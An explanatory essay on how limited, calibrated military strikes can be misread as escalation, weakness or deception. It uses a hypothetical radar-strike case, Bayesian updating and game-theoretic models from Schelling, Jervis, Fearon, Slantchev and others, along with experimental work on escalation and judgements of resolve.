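# How limited military force is misread as escalation or as weakness

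## What calibrated force is meant to say and how it can be misheard

Calibrated force is military force that a state deliberately keeps below what it could use, and whose size, target or timing it chooses to convey a message. A single air raid or a handful of cruise missiles can count if the government could have used more and chose not to. A raid that is small because the attacker has nothing else to send does not count, although it may look much the same from the outside. The side that uses the force is the sender, and the side that must interpret it is the receiver.

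The sender usually wants to convey both resolve, meaning it will fight if it must and accept losses and risks rather than give way, and restraint, meaning it does not want a larger war. It is hard to convey both with the same act. Making a strike gentler provides better evidence of restraint, but it also tends to reduce the sender's own losses and risks, which makes the strike weaker evidence of resolve.

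Suppose the receiver's gunboats fire on the sender's patrol ship in disputed waters and damage it. The next morning, the sender destroys one unmanned radar station on the receiver's coast, killing nobody. It could have sunk the gunboats in port or bombed their base, but does neither. Its officials think they have made it perfectly clear that they will retaliate for attacks on their ships and that they now consider the matter closed.

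### Schelling's language of military action

*Arms and Influence*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1966), gives the classic account of how limited force could carry a message. Schelling treats limited war as a kind of bargaining over both the outcome and the rules of the fighting. The adversaries can seldom negotiate those rules directly, so they propose them by what they do and what they refrain from doing. This leaves "little room for fine print". A proposal has to be simple and rest on landmarks that both sides already recognise, such as a river, a coastline, a national border or the line between nuclear and ordinary explosives. Schelling imagines a map with a pin wherever a bomb has fallen. The enemy can see the limit if all the pins lie on one side of a river, but can only be puzzled if they lie on one side of a line that the bomber drew privately.

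The proportion, place and timing of a strike also convey its meaning. Schelling's main example is the American raid of August 1964 on North Vietnamese torpedo-boat ports, which followed one torpedo-boat attack on an American destroyer and, two days later, the report of another. "The deeds were articulate," he wrote. He also explained what would have made them less clear. A week's delay would have weakened the connection with the provocation, bombing airfields would have blurred it, and daily raids would have made it impossible to tell reprisal from opportunism.

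Schelling argues that a government may use limited force instead of sending a note because words are easy to produce and come from many people in the government, with different nuances and leaks, whereas an act usually requires some sacrifice and shows that somebody in authority ordered it.

For the radar strike to be understood as intended, the receiver has to know about the attack on the ship and accept it as the cause. It has to draw lines at the same landmarks as the sender, notice what the sender left standing, and believe that the sender could have hit it. It also has to see the strike as a government's decision rather than a local commander's. Schelling did not assume that the receiver would be perfectly rational. In her introduction to the 2020 edition of his book, Anne-Marie Slaughter points to his insistence that strategists plan for the "nervous, hot-headed, frightened, desperate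 decision" as well as the cool one. But his account does assume that the two sides share a vocabulary, which may be more demanding than assuming perfect rationality.

Schelling called the Tonkin raid an extreme case, unusually easy to interpret because so little else was going on around it. But he conceded that even this raid may have been less clear to the North Vietnamese than to the Senate committees that applauded it. Historians now generally think that the second attack on the destroyers never took place, which Schelling could not have known. If so, the raid was a reprisal for something Hanoi had not done, and the North Vietnamese, who were supposed to understand its message, could not see the link between provocation and reply.

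Statesmen rarely try to work out how an adversary will see each of their options, the political scientist Robert Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), though one might expect every policy paper to have a section on it. They know that other states' intentions are hard to read, but they generally believe that their own are clear, especially when those intentions are not expansionist.

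### How the radar strike could go wrong

Officials in the receiver's capital might, to begin with, take the strike for escalation. They could do so because it crossed a line that the sender did not see. The sender compared losses, a damaged ship against an empty building, and thought itself moderate. The receiver may compare places: the ship was at sea, and the radar stood on its own soil. (The shoreline is one of Schelling's clearest landmarks, so a sender who had read him attentively might have seen this coming.)

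They could also take the strike for the opening of a larger attack, since air forces destroy radars before big raids so that the defender cannot see what follows. Schelling also distinguishes between a state responding to a blow because it feels challenged and responding because it has to repair a tactical setback. A state that has lost part of its radar cover has the tactical reason to act however it interprets the message, and it may feel it has to act quickly.

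The receiver may also notice the restraint and suspect deception. It may think the sender hit one empty building and announced that the matter was closed so that the receiver would keep its aircraft on the ground while the sender prepared the real attack. This suspicion is hard to dispel, because a sender planning a surprise attack would offer the same reassurances as one who meant them.

The receiver may instead see weakness. If the sender fires one missile at an empty building and hurriedly says that nobody wants a war, the receiver may conclude that the sender dares do no more and send its gunboats out again. The receiver correctly believes that the sender wants to avoid a larger war, but wrongly infers that the sender would not fight one.

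The obvious ways to prevent these misreadings work against each other. A sender that hits more targets to avoid looking weak will look more like an invader. It can add reassurances to counter that impression, but a receiver inclined to see weakness or a trick will treat them as evidence of it.

These errors can have different causes. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) distinguishes mistrust, which is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, from misperception, which is imperfect observation of what it did, and misunderstanding, which concerns beliefs about the other side's beliefs. In the radar case, the receiver may be unsure what its neighbour wants or can do (mistrust), or it may have a garbled report that the station had a crew (misperception). Or it may be clear on both points but wonder whether the sender thinks it is a coward (misunderstanding), in which case letting the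 matter drop looks dangerous.

### When the receiver understands and fights anyway

Retaliation does not prove a misreading. The receiver may believe both halves of the message and still retaliate because it cares more about the disputed waters than about any number of radar stations. A misreading is a false belief about what the sender intended or would do next. A clearer message helps only with that kind of error, so retaliation by a receiver that understood the message calls for a different remedy.

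*"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg 1970) calls the American bombing of North Vietnam "a fair test" of the ideas of Schelling and others about coercion by graduated force, and the policy failed. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who had taken part in the decisions on both Cuba and Vietnam, attributes the failure more to the stakes than to garbled messages. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leaders could comply without endangering their regime, and the matter appeared to be less important to them than to the Americans. Many American officials wrongly assumed that the same was true of Hanoi. Jervis largely agrees. He argues that Washington worried about making its threats credible, when the problem was that the North was willing to fight the war the Americans were threatening. On this account, even a clear and credible threat would have failed. Jervis also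 describes a case from the early 1900s, when Theodore Roosevelt warned the warring factions in Cuba that he would send troops if they raided American property. Both factions believed that American intervention would help them, so they began raiding.

To say that a receiver misread a strike, one has to know what the sender intended, and that is often hard to establish. Officials in the same government want different things from the same strike. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, later maintained that the bombing was meant not only to coerce Hanoi but also to steady the government in Saigon and prove something to allies and domestic critics. Ellsberg dismisses this, comparing it to an arsonist explaining that his true aim was to toast marshmallows. He may be right, but historians have to work with aims that officials restated after the policy had failed.

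Worse, the sender may not have decided what it intends to do. The planners of the graduated campaign wanted to be free at every point to continue, escalate or stop. Since Washington itself had not settled whether the first bombs were the beginning of something larger, "misreading" is too strong a word for whatever Hanoi concluded.

Scholars prefer to study wars, so they know little about how accurate perceptions are when peace holds, according to the summary of another Jervis article in adambrown.info's *Jervis war and misperception*. Crises that ended peacefully may have involved as many misperceptions as those that ended badly.

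### Signals, indices and reputation

To avoid these mistakes, a receiver needs a way to decide what to believe. In 1970 Jervis distinguished signals from indices, and *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jack Snyder's profile of his colleague, traces that distinction through much of the later literature. Signals are statements or acts that a deceiver could produce as easily as an honest state. Indices are evidence that observers believe is too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the state is. Later writers use the terms "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead, which can be confusing because their "costly signal" is close to Jervis's index.

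The spokesman's announcement that the matter is closed is clearly a signal. The missile looks more like an index, since acts use resources, but firing one missile at an empty building uses very few. A state about to invade could do it, and so could a state terrified of war, so it is weak evidence for either half of the message. The receiver would learn more by finding out whether the sender has called up reservists and moved fuel and field hospitals towards the border, or has let its air crews go on leave. A determined deceiver can stage some of that too, and Jervis also wrote about the manipulation of indices. Observers may also disagree about which indicators are credible. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests influence these judgements, so a country's political leaders and its intelligence services may watch the same adversary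 and attend to different things.

The receiver will also consider the sender's reputation for resolve, meaning how resolute others expect it to be because of its past actions. Schelling considered this reputation "one of the few things worth fighting over". Jervis was much less sure how it works. He found neither good theory nor solid evidence on whether it attaches to a leader, a regime or a country, or on how fast it decays. He also separated a state's reputation for doing what it says from its record of standing firm or backing down. If receivers look only at the record, a solemn vow before a strike adds nothing to the signal the strike sends.

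One of Jervis's conjectures applies directly to the radar station. Psychologists had found that people are slow to revise their images of others and discount evidence that does not fit. Jervis conjectured that a state others already think irresolute will therefore get little credit for symbolic acts, and may have to run an obviously high risk or fight a conflict with heavy losses to change their minds. He called this plausible but said that evidence for it was still lacking.

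### The fearful opponent and the aggressor

Much depends on what kind of adversary each side thinks it faces. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two accounts of how states blunder into war. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe them as opposite in substance but alike in kind, because in both a state adopts a policy wrongly expecting the other side to comply.

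In the deterrence model, the defender mistakes an aggressor for a frightened or aggrieved state that a mild response will calm. The aggressor concludes that the defender is weak and pushes further. In the spiral model, the defender mistakes a frightened state for an aggressor and threatens it. The threat confirms that state's fears, and it arms or strikes in what it regards as self-defence, which the defender takes as proof that it was right. People who favour the deterrence model tend to have the 1930s in mind, and people who favour the spiral model the summer of 1914.

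Common habits of mind feed a spiral. According to Snyder's summary of Jervis, leaders overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they do and underestimate how far those opponents are reacting to the leaders' own actions. When American forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, Washington had no aggressive intentions toward China and assumed everyone knew this. It did not realise that the Chinese feared an attack, and China entered the war.

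Contempt can also start a spiral, when a state bullies a neighbour it believes too cowardly to respond. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that such spirals are slower or do not occur, because a firm response disproves the belief that started them. A firm response does not slow a spiral that began in fear, because it seems to confirm the fear. If that is right, a receiver who mistakes the radar strike for weakness may discover the error sooner than one who mistakes it for the first blow of an invasion, though perhaps only after another ship is lost.

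Neither model gives the sender a rule, because one radar station may be too little for an aggressor and too much for a frightened receiver. Snyder stresses that Jervis did not see one-sided conciliation as a simple way out, because real conflicts of interest often underlie the misperceptions. Jervis later gave the more modest advice of "doing things in twos", such as balancing a threat with a concession. The Cuban crisis was settled this way. In Ellsberg's account, Robert Kennedy privately gave the Soviet ambassador an ultimatum and an assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey, while denying that the first was an ultimatum or that the second was part of a bargain.

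## Why the same strike supports different conclusions

A receiver can reason correctly about the radar strike and still be wrong about the sender, because its conclusion depends on what it already believed and on what it thinks different kinds of sender would do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the two.

Suppose the receiver thinks the sender is one of three types: resolved but restrained (R), irresolute (W, for weak) or preparing a larger attack (P). The receiver's prior is the probability it gives each type before the strike. The likelihood for each type is the probability that a sender of that type would respond to the damage to its ship with such a small strike. Let the likelihoods be 0.6 for R, 0.8 for W and 0.5 for P. The irresolute sender is the most likely to strike lightly because it has to do something but is afraid to do more.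 A sender preparing an attack might use a light strike as cover or prefer to begin with a heavy one.

The receiver multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

posterior(R) = prior(R) × 0.6 ÷ [prior(R) × 0.6 + prior(W) × 0.8 + prior(P) × 0.5]

A calm receiver has priors of 0.6 for R and 0.2 for each of the others. The products are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.10, which add up to 0.62, so its new belief in R is 0.36 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.58. A contemptuous receiver starts with 0.6 on W, and a fearful one with 0.6 on P. The table gives each receiver's beliefs in R, W and P, in that order, rounded to two places. The last column is for a heavier strike.

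| Receiver | Before any strike | After the light strike | After a heavier strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.16 | 0.67, 0.04, 0.30 |
| Contemptuous | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.17, 0.69, 0.14 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.47 |
| Fearful | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.21, 0.28, 0.52 | 0.19, 0.03, 0.77 |

After the light strike, one government thinks its opponent is probably restrained, another thinks it is probably a coward, and a third thinks it is probably an invader. All three reasoned soundly and agreed on how likely each type of opponent was to launch such a strike, so their conclusions differ because they held different beliefs about the opponent beforehand.

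The light strike shifted no belief by more than nine percentage points, because all three types of sender were fairly likely to carry one out. Its restraint made every receiver think an attack less likely than before, but the fearful one still thinks an attack more likely than not. If the sender really is resolved and restrained (type R), it has gained almost nothing. The calm and contemptuous receivers now think type R slightly less likely than they did, and the fearful one thinks it more likely by less than one percentage point.

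The sender might therefore try a heavier strike, perhaps on the base the gunboats came from. Suppose a resolved sender would do this with probability 0.3, an irresolute one with probability 0.05 and one preparing an attack with probability 0.4. The contemptuous receiver's belief that the sender is weak would then be 0.18, compared with 0.69 after the light strike, but its belief that an attack is coming would be 0.47 instead of 0.14. The result would be worse with the fearful receiver, which would be more than three-quarters sure of an invasion.

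### What makes a signal costly

The usual remedy in the literature is a costly signal, one too expensive or risky for another type of sender to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can create the cost. They can sink costs by spending money at once on something like a mobilisation, which they cannot recover whatever they decide later. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through. A leader who threatens war on television and then backs down may lose support among voters, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. In the equilibria of Fearon's games (outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy), leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never create the cost and then give way when challenged.

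Any sender can afford the one missile used in the radar strike, so its price does not show resolve. But the strike also carries some risk of war, and a large enough risk can distinguish resolved senders from irresolute ones. Suppose that keeping the gunboats in port is worth 10 to any sender, and that a war would mean a loss of 50 for a resolved sender and 200 for an irresolute one. If the strike carries a 1 per cent risk of war, an irresolute sender faces an expected loss of 2 for a gain of 10, so it will strike too. Only a risk above 5 per cent would deter it, while a resolved sender would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. The strike therefore proves resolve only if the risk is between 5 and 20 per cent, and a government that picks an unmanned station to avoid a war deliberately keeps the risk below that range.

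Tying hands looks more promising, because it needs no extra destruction. The sender's president could announce that the navy will sink the next gunboat that opens fire. If the gunboats stay away, he has to do nothing more, and an irresolute president would hesitate to make such a promise. But the promise is credible only if the receiver believes that the public would punish the president for retreating. If the receiver doubts this and tests him, he will find it harder to back down than if he had kept quiet.

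Some evidence suggests that people respond to such signals roughly as the theory predicts. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, report that both hand-tying and sunk-cost signals affected how members of Israel's parliament judged resolve. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two further kinds. Instalment costs are incurred later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the sender recovers part of them if it follows through, as with bomb shelters, which save lives if war comes. In Quek's experiments, each of the four kinds could raise credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A sender worried about seeming weak might therefore gain more credibility by opening shelters in its coastal towns than by firing a second missile,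 but the other side could misread this as escalation, because a government planning an invasion would open shelters too.

That difficulty applies to most costly signals of resolve. They work because a state that fears war is reluctant to send them, but a state that wants war has no such fear. They therefore help the receiver tell R from W, but are little help in telling R from P.

### When a strong state gains by looking weak

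A state that sees no proof of its opponent's strength cannot safely infer weakness, even if a strong opponent could prove its strength. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) shows why a strong state may prefer to hide it. During bargaining, the stronger state wants its opponent to know its strength so that it can obtain concessions. But if bargaining fails and they fight, it would rather face an opponent that thought it weak and did not prepare. Slantchev's motivating case is China's secret preparation to enter the Korean War in 1950. Mobilising openly might have deterred the Americans, but it would have given away the surprise.

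In the model, one state demands a share of a disputed prize and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal means war, but before fighting, the refusing state can pay for extra arms. It does not know whether its opponent is strong or weak, and extra arms are worth their price only against a strong one. It therefore arms only if its belief that the opponent is strong exceeds a threshold:

threshold = (*k* − *b*<sub>w</sub>) ÷ (*b*<sub>s</sub> − *b*<sub>w</sub>)

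Here *k* is the cost of arming, and *b*<sub>w</sub> and *b*<sub>s</sub> are the amounts by which arming lowers a weak and a strong opponent's chance of winning.

In an invented example of the feint, arming uses resources worth a tenth of the prize. It cuts a weak opponent's chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.15 and a strong one's from 0.90 to 0.70, so the receiver gains from arming only if it thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is above one-third. Each side's losses from war are worth a twentieth of the prize, and the receiver initially thinks strength and weakness equally likely. In one equilibrium, a weak state always demands about 48 per cent of the prize, while a strong state demands 85 per cent half the time and makes the same modest demand as a weak one otherwise. The receiver takes the large demand as proof of strength, refuses it eleven times out of twelve, and arms. It refuses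 the modest demand half the time and does not arm, because it now puts the chance that its opponent is strong at exactly one-third. The strong state does equally well with either demand, because feigning weakness means asking for less but raises its chance of winning a war from 0.70 to 0.90.

Slantchev finds that feints are less common when surprise is more valuable. A receiver that would suffer more from being caught unprepared needs less suspicion before it arms, so it is harder to fool.

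Only part of this result holds in another version of the model that Slantchev analysed, in which both states choose how hard to fight. A strong state still gains if its opponent underrates it, and still sometimes makes the modest demand, but there are no longer equilibria in which the strong state lures its opponent into a war. Slantchev suspects that this is because of the particular formula for deciding who wins. That may be so, but the finding that a strong state may feign weakness to lure an opponent into war still depends on the simpler model.

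Both versions concern demands, and a light strike is not quite a modest demand. Still, Slantchev argues that the same logic holds wherever a threat may provoke countermeasures that would make carrying it out less effective. The radar strike fits that description, since a heavy blow would send the receiver's aircraft to dispersed airfields and its reservists to their units. A fearful receiver that recognizes this might put the chance that an attacker would begin with a light strike at 0.9 instead of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the light strike would then raise its belief in a coming attack from 0.60 to 0.66 instead of lowering it to 0.52, so the receiver would have reason to be alarmed by the sender's restraint.

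Feints can also confuse the sender. Suppose the sender pretends to be weak, and the receiver's gunboats come back in greater numbers. The sender cannot safely treat this boldness as a sign of strength, because the receiver may be acting on the false belief that the sender encouraged. Slantchev points out that this removes one way two overconfident states might otherwise have corrected each other before a war.

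### Different information or different priors

The calm, contemptuous and fearful receivers disagreed because they began with different priors. Many game theorists would want to know why those priors differed. They usually assume common priors, meaning that rational players start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they have learned different things.

*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) drops this assumption. It models two states that bargain while fighting and have different priors about which would prevail if the war went on to a decisive end. Both see the same battles but interpret them through different beliefs, which the paper describes as "how actors think the world works". In the case of the radar strike, the contemptuous government and the fearful one might share every intelligence report and still disagree about the sender.

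Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that different information can produce the same disagreements. In one of their examples, six scenarios are equally likely, and country A would defeat country B only in scenarios 1 and 2. Scenario 2 is true. A's government has narrowed the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, while B's has narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so each gives A one chance in three of winning. Both then learn that scenario 3 is false. A had already excluded it, so its estimate does not change. B has two scenarios left and raises its estimate to one in two. The governments now disagree, although they started with the same prior, learned the same fact and made no mistake.

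Fey and Ramsay also thought that differing priors explain too little. They argued that saying states fight because their priors differ is much like saying states fight because they like to. In their view, if a general's outlook comes from education, culture or experience, it comes from information, and theorists should model it that way. Smith and Stam (2006) replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that their approach was useful for studying how rational adversaries who disagree might settle during a war.

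Fey and Ramsay are right that a prior is a poor place for an explanation to stop. But a sender facing a hostile receiver may not have time to find out how the hostility began, and for its purposes a conviction formed forty years ago at a staff college is close enough to a different prior. What the sender can do about it does depend on the answer, though. If the receiver is fearful because it has intercepted an order for fuel, the sender can explain the order. With common priors, two rational governments could not even go on disagreeing once each knew the other's estimate, knew that the other knew its own, and so on without end. With different priors they could hear each other out completely and part unconvinced. (In a real crisis each has a motive to misstate its estimate, so the exchange might fail in either case.)

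More evidence can reduce the effect of different priors if the receivers agree on what the evidence means. Suppose the gunboats provoke the sender on five occasions, and each time it replies with a light strike. The fearful receiver's belief in a coming attack falls from 0.60 to 0.19, but its belief in weakness rises from 0.20 to 0.66. A second receiver has the same prior but thinks attackers have a 0.9 probability of striking lightly first. After the same five strikes, its belief in an attack rises to 0.81. The two receivers are now fairly sure of opposite conclusions, and both are wrong if the sender is resolved and restrained. However, such a sender would reply lightly all five times only about 8 per cent of the time, and one heavier reply would have been strong evidence against weakness.

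### What makes restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) invert Fearon's games, so that a state has to prove it will not attack. They examine a possible future in which the United States gains overwhelming power from advanced AI and its rivals consider a preventive war to stop it. The gains from aggression could be far larger there than in a dispute over fishing grounds or shipping lanes, but the receiver faces the same kind of problem. It does not know whether the other state is restrained or aggressive, and must decide whether to trust it or to fight before it is too late.

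Sunk costs do not make reassurance credible in this game. Suppose an immediate war would leave the sender 10 units worse off, and an aggressive sender would gain 30 by attacking later. A restrained sender will spend up to 10 on reassurance to avoid the war. An aggressive sender will spend up to 40, because it avoids the war and also keeps its chance at the 30. It can match anything the restrained sender will spend, so the receiver learns nothing from the spending. This reverses the situation when signaling resolve, where a resolved sender is willing to bear more than one that is bluffing.

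A promise that ties the sender's hands can work if an aggressive sender would lose more than 30 by breaking it, because that sender would then keep it. The receiver still does not know which type it faces, but it no longer needs to, because both types will behave the same way. It could also learn the type only if the aggressor were unusual and preferred immediate war to holding an advantage it could not use.

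A penalty of that size is harder to find for promises of restraint than for threats. Voters may well punish a leader who threatens an enemy and then backs down. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader who broke a promise to an enemy, especially if the country profited. However, they cite a survey experiment in which Takei found that audience costs could make assurances credible. They consider reducible costs more promising. For example, a state could place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. The most complete reassurance would be an act that left the state unable to attack even if it wanted to, which they call a foreclosure guarantee.

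In the radar case, the nearest equivalent would be for the sender to give up its means of invasion visibly, by sending its landing ships and fuel tankers to a distant port after the heavier strike. Suppose a resolved sender would take this second step with probability 0.8, an irresolute one with probability 0.9 and one preparing an attack with probability 0.1. The contemptuous receiver, which put the chance of an attack at 0.47 after the heavy strike, now puts it at 0.10. Its belief in weakness recovers somewhat, from 0.18 to 0.33, but its belief in a resolved and restrained sender, which began at 0.20, reaches 0.58. Neither act could have done this alone, since a frightened state would also send its ships away and an invader would also strike hard. This supports Jervis's advice to do things in twos.

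Withdrawing ships has drawbacks. If the sender has misjudged the receiver, it may soon need the forces it has sent away. The receiver may also suspect that the ships will come back, much as Patell and Guest worry that an aggressive state would wait until it had recovered its deposit and attack the next day. Even a receiver that believes the present leaders' promises may fear their successors.

Even a small remaining doubt can be enough to cause war. In Patell and Guest's model, if a sender that promises restraint may later turn aggressive, the receiver holds back only while the probability of that is no greater than *c* ÷ *V*, where *c* is what the receiver would lose by fighting now and *V* is what it would lose if the sender attacked later. If an attack would do ten times as much harm as an immediate war, the limit is a one-in-ten chance. Even the calm receiver, which put the probability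 of an attack at only 0.16 after the light strike, would then fight, despite correctly judging that the sender was probably restrained. The model leaves out much that would make a government hesitate, such as the chance that fighting now would not prevent a later attack.

Fighting also does not necessarily show how much the other side wants. Many theorists argue that battles gradually reveal each side's strength and resolve until the two can agree on terms. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines uncertainty about how far one side wishes to conquer the other, and finds that states that bargain while they fight do not fully reveal this. A receiver that fears conquest may therefore remain afraid after several rounds of limited strikes, even if it has learned a good deal about the sender's aircraft.

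### When receivers do not update correctly

Real governments may also handle evidence badly. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis argued that people fit new evidence to what they already expect. He did not consider this irrational in itself. An ambiguous report means little without some expectation to interpret it by, and scientists work the same way. People go wrong when they overlook how much their expectation shaped their interpretation, and then treat that interpretation as further support for the expectation.

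In the radar strike example, such a receiver counts its prior twice. The fearful government expects an attack, so it interprets the strike as a move to blind its defences. It then treats that interpretation as new evidence for its existing suspicion. If it multiplies by its prior a second time, its belief in a coming attack rises from 0.60 to 0.76, when the strike should have calmed it slightly and lowered that belief to 0.52.

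Jonathan Mercer, another political scientist, proposed a different bias in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). In his theory, people attribute acts they dislike to the other side's character and acts they welcome to its circumstances. Observers who see an adversary stand firm conclude that it is resolute by nature, but if it gives way, they conclude that it had no choice and expect it to stand firm next time. Adversaries can therefore acquire a reputation for resolve but seldom one for weakness. The reverse is true of allies, because observers welcome an ally's firmness and dislike its retreat.

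A fearful receiver that thought like this would attribute a light strike to bad weather, nervous allies or a shortage of missiles, and would leave its belief in an attack at 0.60. It would take a heavy strike as evidence of the sender's character and raise that belief to 0.77. Because only heavy strikes change its belief, its opinion of the sender can only get worse over a long rivalry.

Mercer's theory also implies that the sender has less reason to fear looking weak, because a receiver that welcomes the strike's small size should attribute it to circumstances rather than cowardice. This fear leads many governments to hit harder than they would like. The theory is awkward to apply here, however, because a receiver can resent being attacked and still welcome that the attack was not heavier. One that had expected nothing may resent the strike, while one that had expected a bombing campaign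 may be relieved. Unless analysts establish beforehand what the receiver expected, they can make almost any response fit the theory.

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo's theory of selective attention holds that leaders and intelligence organisations consider different evidence. She argues that leaders rely heavily on vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting foreign leaders in person, and on indicators that their existing views lead them to trust. Intelligence organisations rely more on military capabilities, which they have the staff and expertise to count. After the radar strike, the receiver's president may remember that the sender's foreign minister seemed sincere over dinner, while military intelligence may be looking at the number of missiles the sender still has. Both could draw sensible conclusions from their evidence and still disagree completely.

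### Telling bias from a different prior

To an outside observer, these errors look much like an honest difference in prior beliefs. A government that feared an attack sees a small strike and announces that an attack is coming, whether it judged the strike without bias or counted its suspicion twice.

Receivers with different priors may change their probabilities by different amounts, but if they share the same likelihoods, Bayes' rule requires their odds to change by the same factor. If a light strike has a probability of 0.8 given weakness and 0.5 given a coming attack, seeing one should multiply the odds of weakness against a coming attack by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. The calm receiver's odds go from 1:1 to 1.6:1, the contemptuous receiver's from 3:1 to 4.8:1, and the fearful receiver's from 1:3 to 1.6:3. A different prior could not explain a fall in the fearful receiver's odds of weakness.

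Two receivers could draw different conclusions from the same strike if they disagree about how likely each type of sender is to launch it. For example, a receiver that expects attackers to begin with light strikes could see a light strike as the start of a larger attack. An investigator therefore needs evidence from before the strike of what the receiver thought each type of sender would do. If a government wrote in March that an invader would start with a small raid, its alarm at a small raid in April was at least consistent with that view. If it thought of this only after the raid, it may have adopted the theory to justify its alarm.

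To be consistent, a receiver must also accept that some possible act would have reassured it. Suppose it would see a light strike as cover for an attack, a heavy strike as the start of one, and no strike as an attempt to lull it. It would then treat every option as evidence of an attack, which no prior or set of likelihoods can justify. The probabilities of everything a given type of sender might do must add up to one, so if some acts make an attack look more likely, others must make it look less likely.

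Mercer's bias would be present if the same people judged the same act differently depending on whether they welcomed it, while their other beliefs about the sender and its situation stayed the same. To detect selective attention, an investigator would have to give the president the missile count and see whether he changes his mind. If he had merely overlooked the count, he should do so, at least if he thinks it is accurate. If he dismisses it because it does not fit his view, he has the problem that Jervis described.

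All of these tests depend on knowing what people believed before the event. Governments seldom record those beliefs as probabilities, and officials who reconstruct them later already know how the crisis ended.

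## What experiments show about reading force and resolve

A crisis happens once, so nobody can rerun it to see how the target would have interpreted a lighter strike. An experimenter can show many people the same act, change one detail and compare what they believe. But experiments are artificial, because most participants have nothing at stake and any real force involved is tiny.

### Returning a push

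*Two Eyes for an Eye*, by Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), reports an experiment in which six pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's fingers. Each volunteer rested the left index finger in a moulded support, under a lever fitted with a force sensor. A motor first pressed one person's finger for three seconds with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a letter. The two then took turns, each instructed to press the other's finger with exactly the force they had just felt. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force grew by an average of 38 per cent a turn, a rate that would multiply it about thirteenfold over eight turns.

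Children in a fight often each insist that the other hit harder, and Shergill and colleagues argue that both are reporting what they felt. If a player receives a push of 1 unit, she returns 1.38, which feels to her like 1. Her partner makes the same error and sends back 1.90. She believes that she matched his push and he then nearly doubled the force, and he will believe the same of her when she pushes back again.

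Daniel Wolpert, one of the experimenters, explains the mechanism in The Dish's *Understanding Tit For Tat* (2012). When people move, their brains predict the sensations the movement will cause and subtract them from what they feel. A person who pushes therefore underestimates the push, while the person who receives it has made no prediction and feels it in full. The experimenters checked this by having people match a force applied to their own finger. Those who pressed with their other hand pressed too hard. They came much closer when they used a joystick to control the motor, presumably because the brain does not expect a joystick to produce a push on the finger.

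HealthDay's *Too Much Force May Be With You* (2003) added countries, in brackets, to the children and adults who know this cycle. The mechanism does not transfer to governments, because a government does not feel the force of its own missiles. It learns about the damage it does and suffers in much the same way, from photographs and reports, and has hours or days to compare them. It is also rarely trying to match the last blow exactly. The experiment tested only twelve people, a small sample even for a claim about finger pressure, although the result is large and later work on touch has generally supported it.

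The arithmetic would still apply if governments discounted their own strikes for some other reason. The sender in the radar case knows which targets it considered and rejected, so its strike may seem smaller to it than to anyone else. If each side valued its own strikes at 10 per cent less than the other side did and tried to reply in kind, the force would grow by about 11 per cent a turn and more than double in eight turns, even if neither side was hostile or stupid. But this could produce only one of the misreadings that worry a sender. A player in the finger game may wrongly think that the partner has escalated, but has no reason to think that the partner has lost his nerve.

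Research from the University of Chicago comes a little closer to dealings between governments, because people exchanged money instead of pushes. According to Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate*, they retaliated against selfishness more than they rewarded generosity, even when the slight was illusory. In one game, players treated a partner who took half of a sum from them worse than one who gave them half, although both left them with the same amount. Similarly, a government that attacks its neighbour's radar station but spares the gunboats may feel it has been generous, while the neighbour sees only the loss of the station.

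### What makes a country look resolved

Experiments on resolve use written descriptions instead of actual force. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2021) reports a conjoint experiment, a method for finding out which attributes affect people's choices, with about 2,000 American adults. Each respondent read side-by-side lists of attributes for two countries in a dispute and judged which country was more resolved. A computer chose the attributes at random.

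*Resolve in international politics* (Kertzer 2019), a set of lecture slides, lists the attributes used to describe each country. A country could have high or low capabilities and high or low stakes. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship or something between, and an ally or an adversary of the United States. It had either started the dispute or been its target. So far it had done nothing, made a public threat or mobilised troops. It had stood firm or backed down in an earlier crisis against an ally or an adversary, under the same leader or a different one. The leader was male or female, new or established, and had a long military career, a short one or none. These attributes combine to give more than ten thousand different countries.

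Random assignment makes it unnecessary to test each country separately, which would be impossible with so many. Countries with high capabilities will, on average, resemble those with low capabilities in everything else. If respondents picked the strong countries 58 per cent of the time and the weak ones 42 per cent (invented figures), the effect of capabilities would be 16 percentage points, averaged over all the other attributes.

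Kertzer and colleagues call ordinary citizens "intuitive deterrence theorists" because the Americans they studied relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions to judge resolve, much as deterrence textbooks recommend. Kertzer plots the effects on a scale that runs to 20 percentage points in either direction, so they are tendencies across many choices. A country with one attribute in its favour could easily be judged less resolved than a country with several others.

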